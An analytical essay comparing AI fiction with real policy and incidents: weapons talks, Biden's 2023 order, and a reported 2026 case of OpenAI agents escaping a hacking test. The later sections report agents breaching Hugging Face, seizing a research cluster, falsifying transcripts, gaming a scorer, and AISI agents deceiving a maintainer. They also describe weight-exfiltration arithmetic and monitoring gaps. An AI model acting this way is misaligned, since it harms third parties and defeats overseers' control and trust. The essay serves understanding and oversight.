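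In November 2017 campaigners in Geneva showed delegates *Slaughterbots*, a film of about eight minutes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made it with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Its weapons are palm-sized drones rather than humanoid robots. A salesman on a stage demonstrates one that recognises a face, flies at it and sets off a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and student activists.

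This is a much better threat model than *The Terminator*. People start the attacks, for political reasons. The drones only need to find a face, so they do not have to be sentient or even very clever. The time to intervene is before factories mass-produce them. Scharre still thought it misleading. He doubted that governments would mass-produce such drones for killing civilians and argued that defences against small drones already existed. Russell and his colleagues replied that they had seen senior defence officials dismiss the risk because their experts didn't believe in "the Skynet thing", although people could use the weapons for mass killing without any Skynet. Those officials had treated doubts about the Terminator scenario as a reason to dismiss a different danger.

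Scharre and Russell argued about production, defences and motives, which are questions that evidence can help settle, and some evidence has since become available. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes autonomous drones and ground robots as an important feature of Ukraine's defence against Russia. There is no good evidence that *Slaughterbots* changed any government's position.

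A House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. It wanted the British government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, keep them under human control and press for an international ban on AI in nuclear command. Such a ban would have prevented the war in *The Terminator*, but the resemblance doesn't show that the film influenced the committee. Generals and engineers were arguing about automated launches before the film came out, as the making of *WarGames* shows.

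The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that after a week of talks in November 2026, the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the failure to Russia, which blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States.

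Countries that are developing autonomous weapons have so far prevented a treaty on them, even though campaigners have used the phrase "killer robots" for more than a decade. If films had frightened governments into over-regulating, it would probably show in this debate. These countries' military interests explain the outcome much better than films do.

### The humanoid and the target list

Most military AI looks nothing like a Terminator. Armies use it to search satellite images, jam enemy communications, guide drones and propose targets. The last of these shows how far the picture is from the systems in use:

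| Part | The Terminator | AI-assisted target selection |
|---|---|---|
| What acts | A humanoid robot, alone | Military staff with software that proposes targets |
| What makes it act | Skynet, which wants humanity dead | Orders, and pressure to strike more targets faster |
| What it must be able to do | Pass for human, find one person and kill her | Combine images and other data into a list of likely targets |
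| Route of the harm | The robot hunts its victim down | A wrong or outdated entry gets onto the list, and nobody catches it before the strike |
| Where it can be stopped | By crushing the robot | In the upkeep of the data, the checks before approval and the pace of the work |

In the first film, the Terminator works through the women named Sarah Connor in the phone book, kills two who are not its target, and then shoots the real Sarah's flatmate, believing she is Sarah. In the film these deaths are steps in a deliberate hunt, but when real weapons are used against a target list, mistaken identity is the main danger to civilians. Requiring a person to approve every strike may not prevent such mistakes, because approval only helps if that person has the time and information to disagree. Jungherr and colleagues cite research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion, and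 note that time pressure can turn human oversight into a formality.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has made this more than a theoretical worry. Maven, an AI-enabled system from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages one target every minute and a half, but many people worked in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular target. One strike in the war hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

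Maven's use in the campaign is well established, but its part in the Minab strike is not. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

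If the press reports about the intelligence are right, the place to intervene was an old database entry, which somebody could have corrected without knowing anything about AI. If a human did approve the strike, a ban on weapons that attack without human approval would not have applied to it. Shortly before the November talks, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* what the proposed rules would mean for "algorithmic warfare" of this kind. It is a fair question for anyone who hopes that a treaty on killer robots would have protected the children in Minab.

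The public is more uneasy about weapons that act without human intervention than about AI that identifies targets, the use at issue in the Minab reports. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, in January 2026, the month before the war began. They asked how appropriate people found six military uses of AI, three of which involved lethal force. Of those three, respondents were most accepting of AI that identifies targets for future air strikes. In every country they were least accepting of a system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were no less supportive of military AI overall, but clearly less supportive of that system.

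People thus object most to the use that looks most like the film, though they may not have got the objection from it. The survey had no questions about fiction, and there are good moral reasons for wanting a human to answer for a killing. But if officials and the public look for danger only in fully autonomous weapons, they will pay less attention to target lists. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, raises a similar worry about the US defence bureaucracy, where talk of Terminators may distract from more ordinary uses of AI, such as data processing, analysis and decision support.

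### Does fiction push policy towards pauses and licences?

An article in an American law review extends the complaint about Hollywood from weapons to AI policy in general. Films and television series have for decades shown computers and robots that rebel, malfunction and kill, and the article draws on social science research to argue that such stories lead audiences to see AI negatively. People now call AI an existential threat and propose that companies pause development, that legislatures impose a moratorium, or that a new federal agency license advanced systems. All of these proposals have drawbacks. People tend to prefer whatever arrangement already exists, so a pause could be hard to lift, and licensing could slow innovation and make a country less competitive. Policymakers should therefore allow for the distorting influence of science fiction before they decide.

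The first premise is mostly right. Science fiction has many murderous machines, although it also has helpful ones, such as Data in *Star Trek*.

The second premise, that the stories make people think worse of AI, has much weaker support. Young and Carpenter found an effect only among devoted fans, and Bingaman and colleagues found no significant effect from Skynet and Ultron by themselves. Years of exposure could still have had an effect that neither experiment could detect. But the article's argument depends on a distortion large enough to affect policy, and nobody has found one that large.

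The argument also assumes that fear leads people to support restrictions, and the evidence for this is mixed. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a frightening message about extinction from AI had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause, while a hopeful message did more to increase support for regulation in general. Fear may well increase support for pauses in particular, as the article implies, but the experiment tested messages about real risks, not scenes from films. In the nine-country survey, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them think their own country must have a technology if it is dangerous.

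The drawbacks of pauses and licences deserve attention, but they have little to do with fiction. A moratorium would be just as hard to lift if people had wanted it for excellent reasons. The preference for existing arrangements that would help keep a moratorium in place also favours going without a licensing system where none exists.

Correcting public opinion for the influence of fiction would be difficult, because nobody knows how large that influence is, and it would be odd to correct for films alone. Of the news coverage that Brewer and colleagues studied in 2020, 55 per cent presented AI as progress and 33 per cent as a danger out of control. Following technology news predicted changes in people's support for AI, whereas watching science fiction did so only under certain conditions. A policymaker who wanted to remove the media's influence from public opinion would have to start with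 the news, and might end up more worried about AI than before, because more of the coverage was favourable.

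## Mission: Impossible and the US executive order of 2023

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the most comprehensive order on AI that any US president had issued. An executive order directs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it. On the day of the signing, a news report quoted one of Biden's aides on a Mission: Impossible film, and within days several outlets gave the film some of the credit for the order.

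### The Entity

The Entity, the villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), is the clearest recent fictional example of a hidden AI. It begins as a cyber weapon, which its makers test by sabotaging a Russian submarine. It becomes sentient and stops obeying them. It shows the crew an enemy vessel that isn't there, and they sink their own submarine with a torpedo. The Entity then disappears into the world's computer networks.

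From there the AI can get into defence, intelligence and financial systems. Nobody can find it, partly because it can falsify whatever people would use to look for it. It removes its human helper from camera footage, and it imitates a teammate's voice over the radio to send Cruise's character the wrong way. US intelligence has rows of typists copying files onto paper because nobody trusts what is on a screen any more.

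The film has a kind of off-switch. The Entity's original source code is still in a locked chamber in the sunken submarine, and anyone who reaches it with a two-part key can destroy or control the Entity. Most governments in the film want to control it. The film largely leaves out the resentful machine, since the Entity is sentient but shows little anger and kills mainly to keep others from getting the key.

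### One sentence from Bruce Reed

Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched the film with Biden at Camp David. Reed oversaw national AI policy, according to Tech Policy Press' *Bruce Reed*. He described the evening to the Associated Press, which quoted one sentence about it in *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023). Reed said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI" before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about". The sentence implies that Biden was worried beforehand, and it doesn't mention the order.

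Reed said more about what Biden had seen of real AI than about the film. He said the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake images of himself and his dog and hearing how software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Boak and O'Brien describe the film as something Biden watched to relax, and as a sign that he couldn't get away from AI.

Other outlets made more of it. Hagy and Jones (2023), in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden’s new order*, wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign. Further down, they acknowledged that it was unclear when he had seen the film and that the order had been months in the making. *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security* (2023) said that the film "particularly alarmed" the president and that his concerns "culminated" in the order. The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started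 taking AI seriously after watching Mission* went furthest, since its headline traces Biden's serious interest in AI to the film. All of them relied on one sentence from Reed. GameSpot's *Mission Impossible* used the same sentence but reported only what Reed had said, that Biden had become more worried.

### The dates

| 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early April | Aides demonstrate ChatGPT to Biden in the Oval Office |
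| June | Biden meets AI experts in San Francisco; officials are already preparing executive orders |
| 12 July | *Dead Reckoning Part One* opens in the United States |
| 21 July | Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments; the White House announces that it is developing an executive order |
| Date unknown | Biden watches the film at Camp David |
| 26 October | Biden and his aides go through the final text in a 30-minute meeting that lasts 70 |
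| 30 October | Biden signs the order |

In *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, a June 2023 CNN report, Diamond describes a meeting where an aide had ChatGPT turn a Supreme Court case between New Jersey and Delaware into a Bruce Springsteen song. The meeting also covered cybersecurity and jobs, and Biden ended it by reminding his staff that AI should be a top priority. Senior officials were soon meeting two or three times a week. The fake pictures that Reed mentioned are from the same period, since ABC News' *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order* places them in an April lesson on AI.

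The companies' commitments came nine days after the film opened, but CNN had reported in June that they were coming. The companies promised to test their models for dangers in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). The White House's announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, also mentioned the planned executive order.

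So the film did not give Biden the idea of issuing an order. It could still have affected the order's contents, because his staff had about three more months to write them.

### Where the order resembles the film

The order fills 36 pages in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and the passages closest to the film come early. One is the definition of a "dual-use foundation model". A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. To count as dual-use, it had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) and be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

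- helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyber attacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The Entity does the last two. But the definition is based on what a model can do and leaves out sentience and motive, which makes it a better guide to the danger than the film is.

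The definition also covered models that somebody could easily modify to do these things, which no one in the film does. Paul Scharre, who writes about military technology, explained why in notes for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone else can train the refusals away for a few hundred dollars.

Companies building these models had to report to the government on their training plans, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers look for ways to make a system do harm. Until official testing guidance existed, the reports had to include any tests for "self-replication or propagation". This is the order's closest match to the Entity's escape into the networks. The reporting on weights also has a parallel in the film, where governments race for the code that controls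 the Entity.

The order's reporting thresholds have nothing in common with the film. Until the Commerce Department replaced them, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second also had to report the clusters' locations. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of exactly that size would need 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 10<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the general threshold, and in practice it would take longer.

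Training a large model takes so much hardware that it is hard to hide, and this rule relied on that. The film begins after training, when it is too late to use this control. The rule counted only the computation used in training, so it would not have helped anyone find copies of a model afterwards. What an escaped copy would need to keep running is a separate question.

The Entity imitates a teammate's voice, the same trick that had alarmed Biden in real life. The order required the Commerce Department to study ways of labelling AI-made content, including *watermarking*, which embeds a hard-to-remove mark in a picture or recording. That would not have stopped the Entity, which had no reason to label its fakes. The order's plan for agencies to authenticate their own official content would have been more useful because it helps people recognise what is genuine, which is much the same purpose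 as that of the film's typists.

The order did least to address the Entity's origin. Its reporting duty applied to companies, so it would not have covered a cyber weapon that an intelligence agency built for itself. Its rules for the government's own AI exempted national security systems. The order left those to a memorandum, which the White House published almost a year later as *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

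### The rest of the order

Most of the order has no counterpart in the film. For biology, it asked for a system to screen the customers of companies that make DNA to order, and the sequences those customers request. It also told agencies that fund life-science research to require researchers to buy only from suppliers that follow the system. This is a real control point because a person who designs a virus with an AI's help still has to get the material to make it.

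The order encouraged regulators to fight fraud by acting against AI-assisted robocalls. It addressed discrimination by software that screens tenants or job applicants, and it commissioned a report on AI in sentencing, bail and policing. It asked for studies of job losses and guidance on paying people whose work an AI monitors. It told every agency to appoint a chief AI officer and to apply minimum safeguards where the agency's own AI affects people's rights or safety. It also made it easier for AI specialists to get visas.

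Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counts 150 tasks that the order gave to federal bodies. Safety testing, critical infrastructure, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction together account for 23 of them, or 15 per cent, and hiring AI specialists into the government accounts for 21. The researchers warn that the tasks differ greatly in size, so these shares don't measure importance. The company reporting rule probably mattered more than a dozen hiring tasks. Still, protection from the Entity would not have required most of the order. *On the Executive Order*, a close reading on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the order mostly demanded reports, nearly all from within the government.

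### How much the film can have done

Reed is a good witness because he was in the room and oversaw AI policy, and the order made whoever held his post the chair of the new White House AI Council. His remark is decent evidence that the film added to Biden's worries, but neither he nor anyone else has supplied evidence that it changed the order. The case is weaker than that of Reagan and *WarGames*, where the film at least led the president to ask a question.

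The order's phrases about evading control and self-replication therefore resemble the film, but they more likely came from the AI companies. In March 2023, four months before the film opened, OpenAI published results from an outside group's tests of whether its model GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. The full text of the companies' July commitments also listed self-replication among the abilities to examine. The people drafting the order could have taken the idea from either source.

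In their Associated Press report, Boak and O'Brien write that the possibility of false images and sounds led Biden to give priority to labelling and watermarking in the order, and that he wanted to protect older Americans from scam calls in a relative's voice. They also link his sense of urgency to social media, which he thought the government had tackled too late. They do not link the film to any policy in the order.

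The film may have influenced the order without leaving public evidence. A president who has just watched an AI sink a submarine might insist on keeping a clause that his advisers were ready to drop. Dated drafts could test this, but the White House has not published any. If they showed that the words about evading human control first appeared after the weekend at Camp David, the claim of influence would be more credible.

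If the film influenced the order, it probably did little harm. It draws attention to AI deceiving people and spreading through networks, and researchers were already testing for both. It wrongly shows the danger beginning when the machine becomes self-aware and ending when someone reaches the right piece of code, but neither idea got into the order.

### After January 2025

Donald Trump cancelled the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty for companies. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version of that duty in September 2024 but never finalized it. Three days after the cancellation, Trump signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), a later order, cites that one as its starting point. The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>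 operations is no longer part of a federal reporting rule, but a 2025 California law uses it.

Some less dramatic provisions lasted better. Brookings' *One year later, how has the White House AI Executive Order delivered* calls the budget office's guidance on agencies' own use of AI perhaps the order's most consequential product. The Trump administration replaced that guidance in April 2025 but kept the chief AI officers and a set of minimum safeguards for high-impact uses. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 also kept the idea that federally funded researchers should buy DNA only from suppliers who screen orders.

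Government testing of new models returned in a different form on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. The new order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, whereas Biden's order required companies to report test results. The new order also drops the computing threshold and selects models by a classified test of their cyber abilities. The administration has not relied only on voluntary cooperation, as the Congressional Research Service also records that it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

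The 2026 order therefore uses only one of the three dangers in Biden's definition, cyber attack, to determine which models it covers. Its test does not include evading human control through deception, the Entity's main skill.

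## The OpenAI test escape of July 2026 and the hidden AI

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, though no human had told them to. People immediately compared the incident to films. In the comments under Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), one reader called it the plot of *Terminator 2*, and another corrected this to *Terminator 3*, in which Skynet turns out to have no core.

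The comparison to fiction's hidden AI is about half right. The agents did move through other people's networks, and for about a week nobody knew whose they were. But as far as anyone has reported, the models themselves never left OpenAI, so OpenAI could stop them.

### A test that some agents could not pass

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use one particular flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. The agents ran their commands in *sandboxes*, which are isolated virtual computers. These sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with hacking, because it wanted to know what the models could do without them.

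Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages to each other.

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, without exchanging messages. Two staff members of METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how an agent with an unsolvable task found a way to leave a request for help where other agents could read it. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

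In July, OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. But according to METR, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any task without doing the hacking. They had read a published paper on ExploitGym that describes a second check on whether an agent used the intended flaw, and they spent the following days looking for a way to fool that check. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, METR classified about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scoring and about 30 as mainly seeking answers or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the second check, so the agents could have passed by handing in their flags on the first night, and the break-in didn't improve their scores.

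The classification of motives is the weakest part of the investigation. The investigators had six days to review about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable. Still, OpenAI and METR agree on the main point, that the agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody has found a point at which a model became self-aware.

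### How people noticed, and how it ended

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when the language model it uses to sort through security alerts flagged it. Staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI system had run the whole attack, and said it did not know which model was responsible.

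OpenAI took longer, although it had several chances. Its agents had been leaving each other notes during training since May, and one of its teams saw some of this late that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that those on call advised there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity crashed a shared internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

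The first alert to produce a useful lead came on 19 July and concerned OpenAI's own systems. After targeting Hugging Face, the agents had obtained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and the two companies compared their findings. Hugging Face's investigation had already turned up the name of an OpenAI server, even though the agents had passed through a series of other people's services.

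The attack had ended by then. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators METR had identified. METR couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. At least one treated the loss of access as a service fault and waited for access to return.

OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the main model's family and locking away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference related to that model, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed.

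Some commentators wondered whether this and similar incidents were publicity stunts to show off powerful products, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That is hard to believe here, because Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents they were, and OpenAI's own account is largely a list of warnings it failed to act on.

### Four events that films treat as one

In *Dead Reckoning*, the Entity turns on its makers, disappears into the world's networks and survives there, all more or less in one step. With a real system, several different events could be called an escape, and they differ in where the model's weights end up.

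| What happens | Where the weights are | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acts outside its test | With the developer | The developer, by ending the run |
| Agents use the developer's computers without permission | With the developer, perhaps in extra copies | The developer, once it finds them |
| A model copies its weights out (self-exfiltration) | On somebody else's computers as well | Whoever owns or rents out those computers |
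| Someone leaves a copy of an openly released model running unattended | With everyone who downloaded them | Whoever hosts that copy, though not the others |

In July, the agents acted outside their test. A sandbox only carries out commands, while the model that issues them runs elsewhere on the developer's machines. When the agents "escaped", their commands reached further and further beyond the sandbox, but the model's weights did not move. OpenAI describes stolen credentials, private data and source code, but no copied weights. The agents therefore depended on OpenAI's servers for every step of their reasoning.

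The agents also came close to the behaviour in the next row, setting up an unauthorised deployment on their developer's own servers. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) had warned that agents might do this. In July the agents pooled the computing power of separate test runs for projects nobody had assigned, and then took over a research cluster. This was unauthorised use of OpenAI's computers by any ordinary meaning. But OpenAI does not report that they used the cluster to start extra copies of a model. That would have been much more serious, because ending the original test runs would not have stopped the copies.

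An openly released model doesn't have to escape, because anyone can download its weights. Hugging Face used such a model in its own investigation. It first gave the attack logs to commercial models, but their filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines. Until 20 July, Hugging Face could not know whether the attacker was also using an open model. If so, there would have been no developer to call, and no single company could have ended the attack by stopping inference.

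### What lasting independence would take

To keep operating away from its developer, a model would need its weights, computers powerful enough to run them, money to pay for the computers, and a way to avoid detection for as long as it ran. The first two are demanding, as simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. That is 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). The time it takes to copy them out is the size divided by the speed of the connection:

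- at 100 megabytes (MB) per second, 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 10<sup>8</sup> = 10<sup>4</sup> seconds, or about 2.8 hours;
- at 1 MB per second, 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 10<sup>6</sup> = 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 11.6 days.

The copy then needs somewhere to run. A server with eight AI chips of 141 GB each has 1,128 GB of memory. The weights fill all but 128 GB of this, and the model needs the rest to keep track of the text it is working on, so it barely fits. At two bytes per weight, it would not fit. Someone could also compress the weights to half a byte each, which usually makes the model somewhat worse. The slow transfer would then take under six days, and four chips would be enough. The example therefore gives a rough idea of the size of the problem, but a developer could not rely on these limits as a barrier.

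It does suggest some useful controls. One is a speed limit on outgoing connections from wherever the weights are stored. A limit of 1 MB per second turns a theft that takes an afternoon into one that takes a week and a half, whether the thief is a model, a spy or an employee. Another is an alarm on large transfers, since 1,000 GB is much harder to move unnoticed than a password of a few bytes. One private file that the agents took from Hugging Face was 731 MB, less than a thousandth of the size of the weights in the example.

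A speed limit only slows a leak, though, and someone still has to notice the leak and stop it. The agents reached the internet on 8 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to them came on 19 July. Over those eleven days, a leak of 1 MB per second would have carried out about 950 GB, nearly all of the imaginary model.

Controls are also possible at the destination. Eight-chip servers are expensive, and most people who want one rent it from a cloud company, which can check who its customers are and whether they pay with stolen cards. How well these checks would work is disputed. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, METR (2024) considered what would happen if AI agents were already running outside anyone's control and trying to multiply. The researchers had expected a lack of money and hardware to hold the agents back, but changed their minds about both. The agents would earn hundreds of millions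 of dollars a year if they captured 5 per cent of the market in one kind of email fraud, in which criminals impersonate business contacts. They could also get chips in many ways without a legal identity. METR found no decisive barrier to such agents growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers.

METR's analysis was theoretical, and it assumed the 5 per cent to show the size of the market, not to forecast what agents would capture. It also assumed that the weights had already left the company. But if the analysis was roughly right, a government would be unwise to count on a lack of money or chips to contain an escaped model. It would probably do better to intervene earlier, when 1,000 GB has to leave one company's building.

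### What tests of self-replication have found

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to measure these abilities directly. Its set of tests, RepliBench, breaks self-replication into parts: obtaining the weights, obtaining computers, installing a copy on them, and keeping it running. In one task the model has to get past a financial service's identity checks for new customers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models had succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

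Models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as getting money and computing power, and worst at installing a copy and keeping access to the machine. AISI thought they were unlikely to complete the whole sequence in real conditions, where they would also have to remain undetected. It had not seen any model try to replicate without being prompted.

An agent is less likely to complete a series of steps than any one of them, but repeated attempts improve its odds. With an independent 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages, an agent would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time (0.6<sup>4</sup>). With ten independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 75 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, since AISI's 60 per cent comes from simplified tasks, and in practice every failed attempt gives somebody a chance to notice. But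 the July agents did work in large numbers, and when one found a way past an obstacle, it posted the method for the others, so later agents didn't have to start from the beginning.

AISI's scores are also dated, because its report covers models released up to October 2025, which are well behind the ones in the July incident. For 2026, the best evidence concerns what agents might do inside the companies that build them. METR studied this early in the year, and 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains the work for general readers. The worry was "rogue deployments", in which agents run on a company's computers without its permission. The suggested motive was mundane. Companies train their models to solve problems by whatever means they can find, and the agents routinely tried to cheat on the hardest tasks. METR expected that such deployments could become substantially more robust "in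 the coming months", in a passage quoted in Vermes's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*. About two months after the report came out, OpenAI's agents had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

Agents in one of AISI's own hacking tests then took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

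AISI states explicitly that no model escaped. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so they had no containment to break. Its staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, a much faster response than OpenAI's. But the behaviour began four days after OpenAI's disclosure, and AISI was still running hacking agents on the open internet without any monitoring designed to watch them in real time.

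### Where the picture helps

The fictional hidden AI does prompt one very good question, which is whether other copies exist. After the July incident, OpenAI had to find out which versions of the model existed, where they were and whether any were still running. It overlooked one version for six days after reporting that the whole family had been shut down. That version was on OpenAI's own computers, and no one has described any attempt to hide it. A company that has never kept an exact list of its copies could not track them all down quickly in an emergency.

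Stopping the copies isn't enough either, because agents leave files and accounts behind. On 19 July a different OpenAI model, in a separate test, found keys that earlier agents had stored, and used them to regain administrator access. At AISI, one agent left accounts and instructions in public for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. In both cases the danger came from what earlier agents had left behind rather than from an AI hiding in the network. Security staff know how to search for leftover files and accounts.

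### Where it misleads

The Entity hides on purpose. Kahn and Forlini (2026) hint at a similar intent in their headline, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, but the evidence on whether OpenAI's models meant to hide is mixed.

METR found that the July agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all as small tests of the technique, and that at least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts. This closely resembles the Entity removing its human helper from camera footage. But in the cases METR saw, the agents' written reasoning was about getting the automatic scorer to accept their work as a proper solution. They also frequently looked for ways round automated security checks that blocked their next move. Reasoning about how to avoid detection by people was very rare and weak.

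METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking and found between three and six, none of which did so.

The AISI agent went further in deceiving people. It sent its traffic through a network that disguises where messages come from. When someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. AISI attributes this to the task as well. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and it did so because deception looked like a way to finish the job.

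An agent that has no wish to hide and is only trying to pass a test may still falsify its records if that helps. A rule that applied only to systems with a proven intention to escape human control could easily have missed both incidents. Investigators can establish where an agent went, what it altered and whether it had permission much more easily than what it intended.

The picture is also misleading about why nobody noticed the July agents, which was mostly that nobody was looking. OpenAI already had monitors that read the reasoning its models write out as they work, but it did not run them on these tests. It now says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, and it probably benefits from some hindsight, because OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour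 after studying the incident. Even so, the main problem was a lack of attention, because ordinary security alerts had gone off in June and early July without any such monitor.

The picture also leaves out the hardware. By OpenAI's account, the July agents used a substantial amount of computing power just finding a way to the internet. OpenAI supplied that power, in data centres whose location it knew. An inspector could examine the storage systems, network connections, server rooms and customer accounts before anything went wrong, but a legislator who imagines the Entity sees a danger that is everywhere and nothing to inspect.

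### The official response

Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, The Decoder reports. The police therefore had a complaint about what turned out to be a business partner's test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, and that the incident was likely to raise questions about liability and disclosure. Laws against hacking, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, generally require that a person meant to get in, and in this case no person did.

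In the United States, legislators responded with bills on shutdown controls. In Britain, AISI, the government body that tests AI for dangers, had to report its own incident. It told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and other affected parties what its agents had done. It also promised live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and arranged for METR to review the case.

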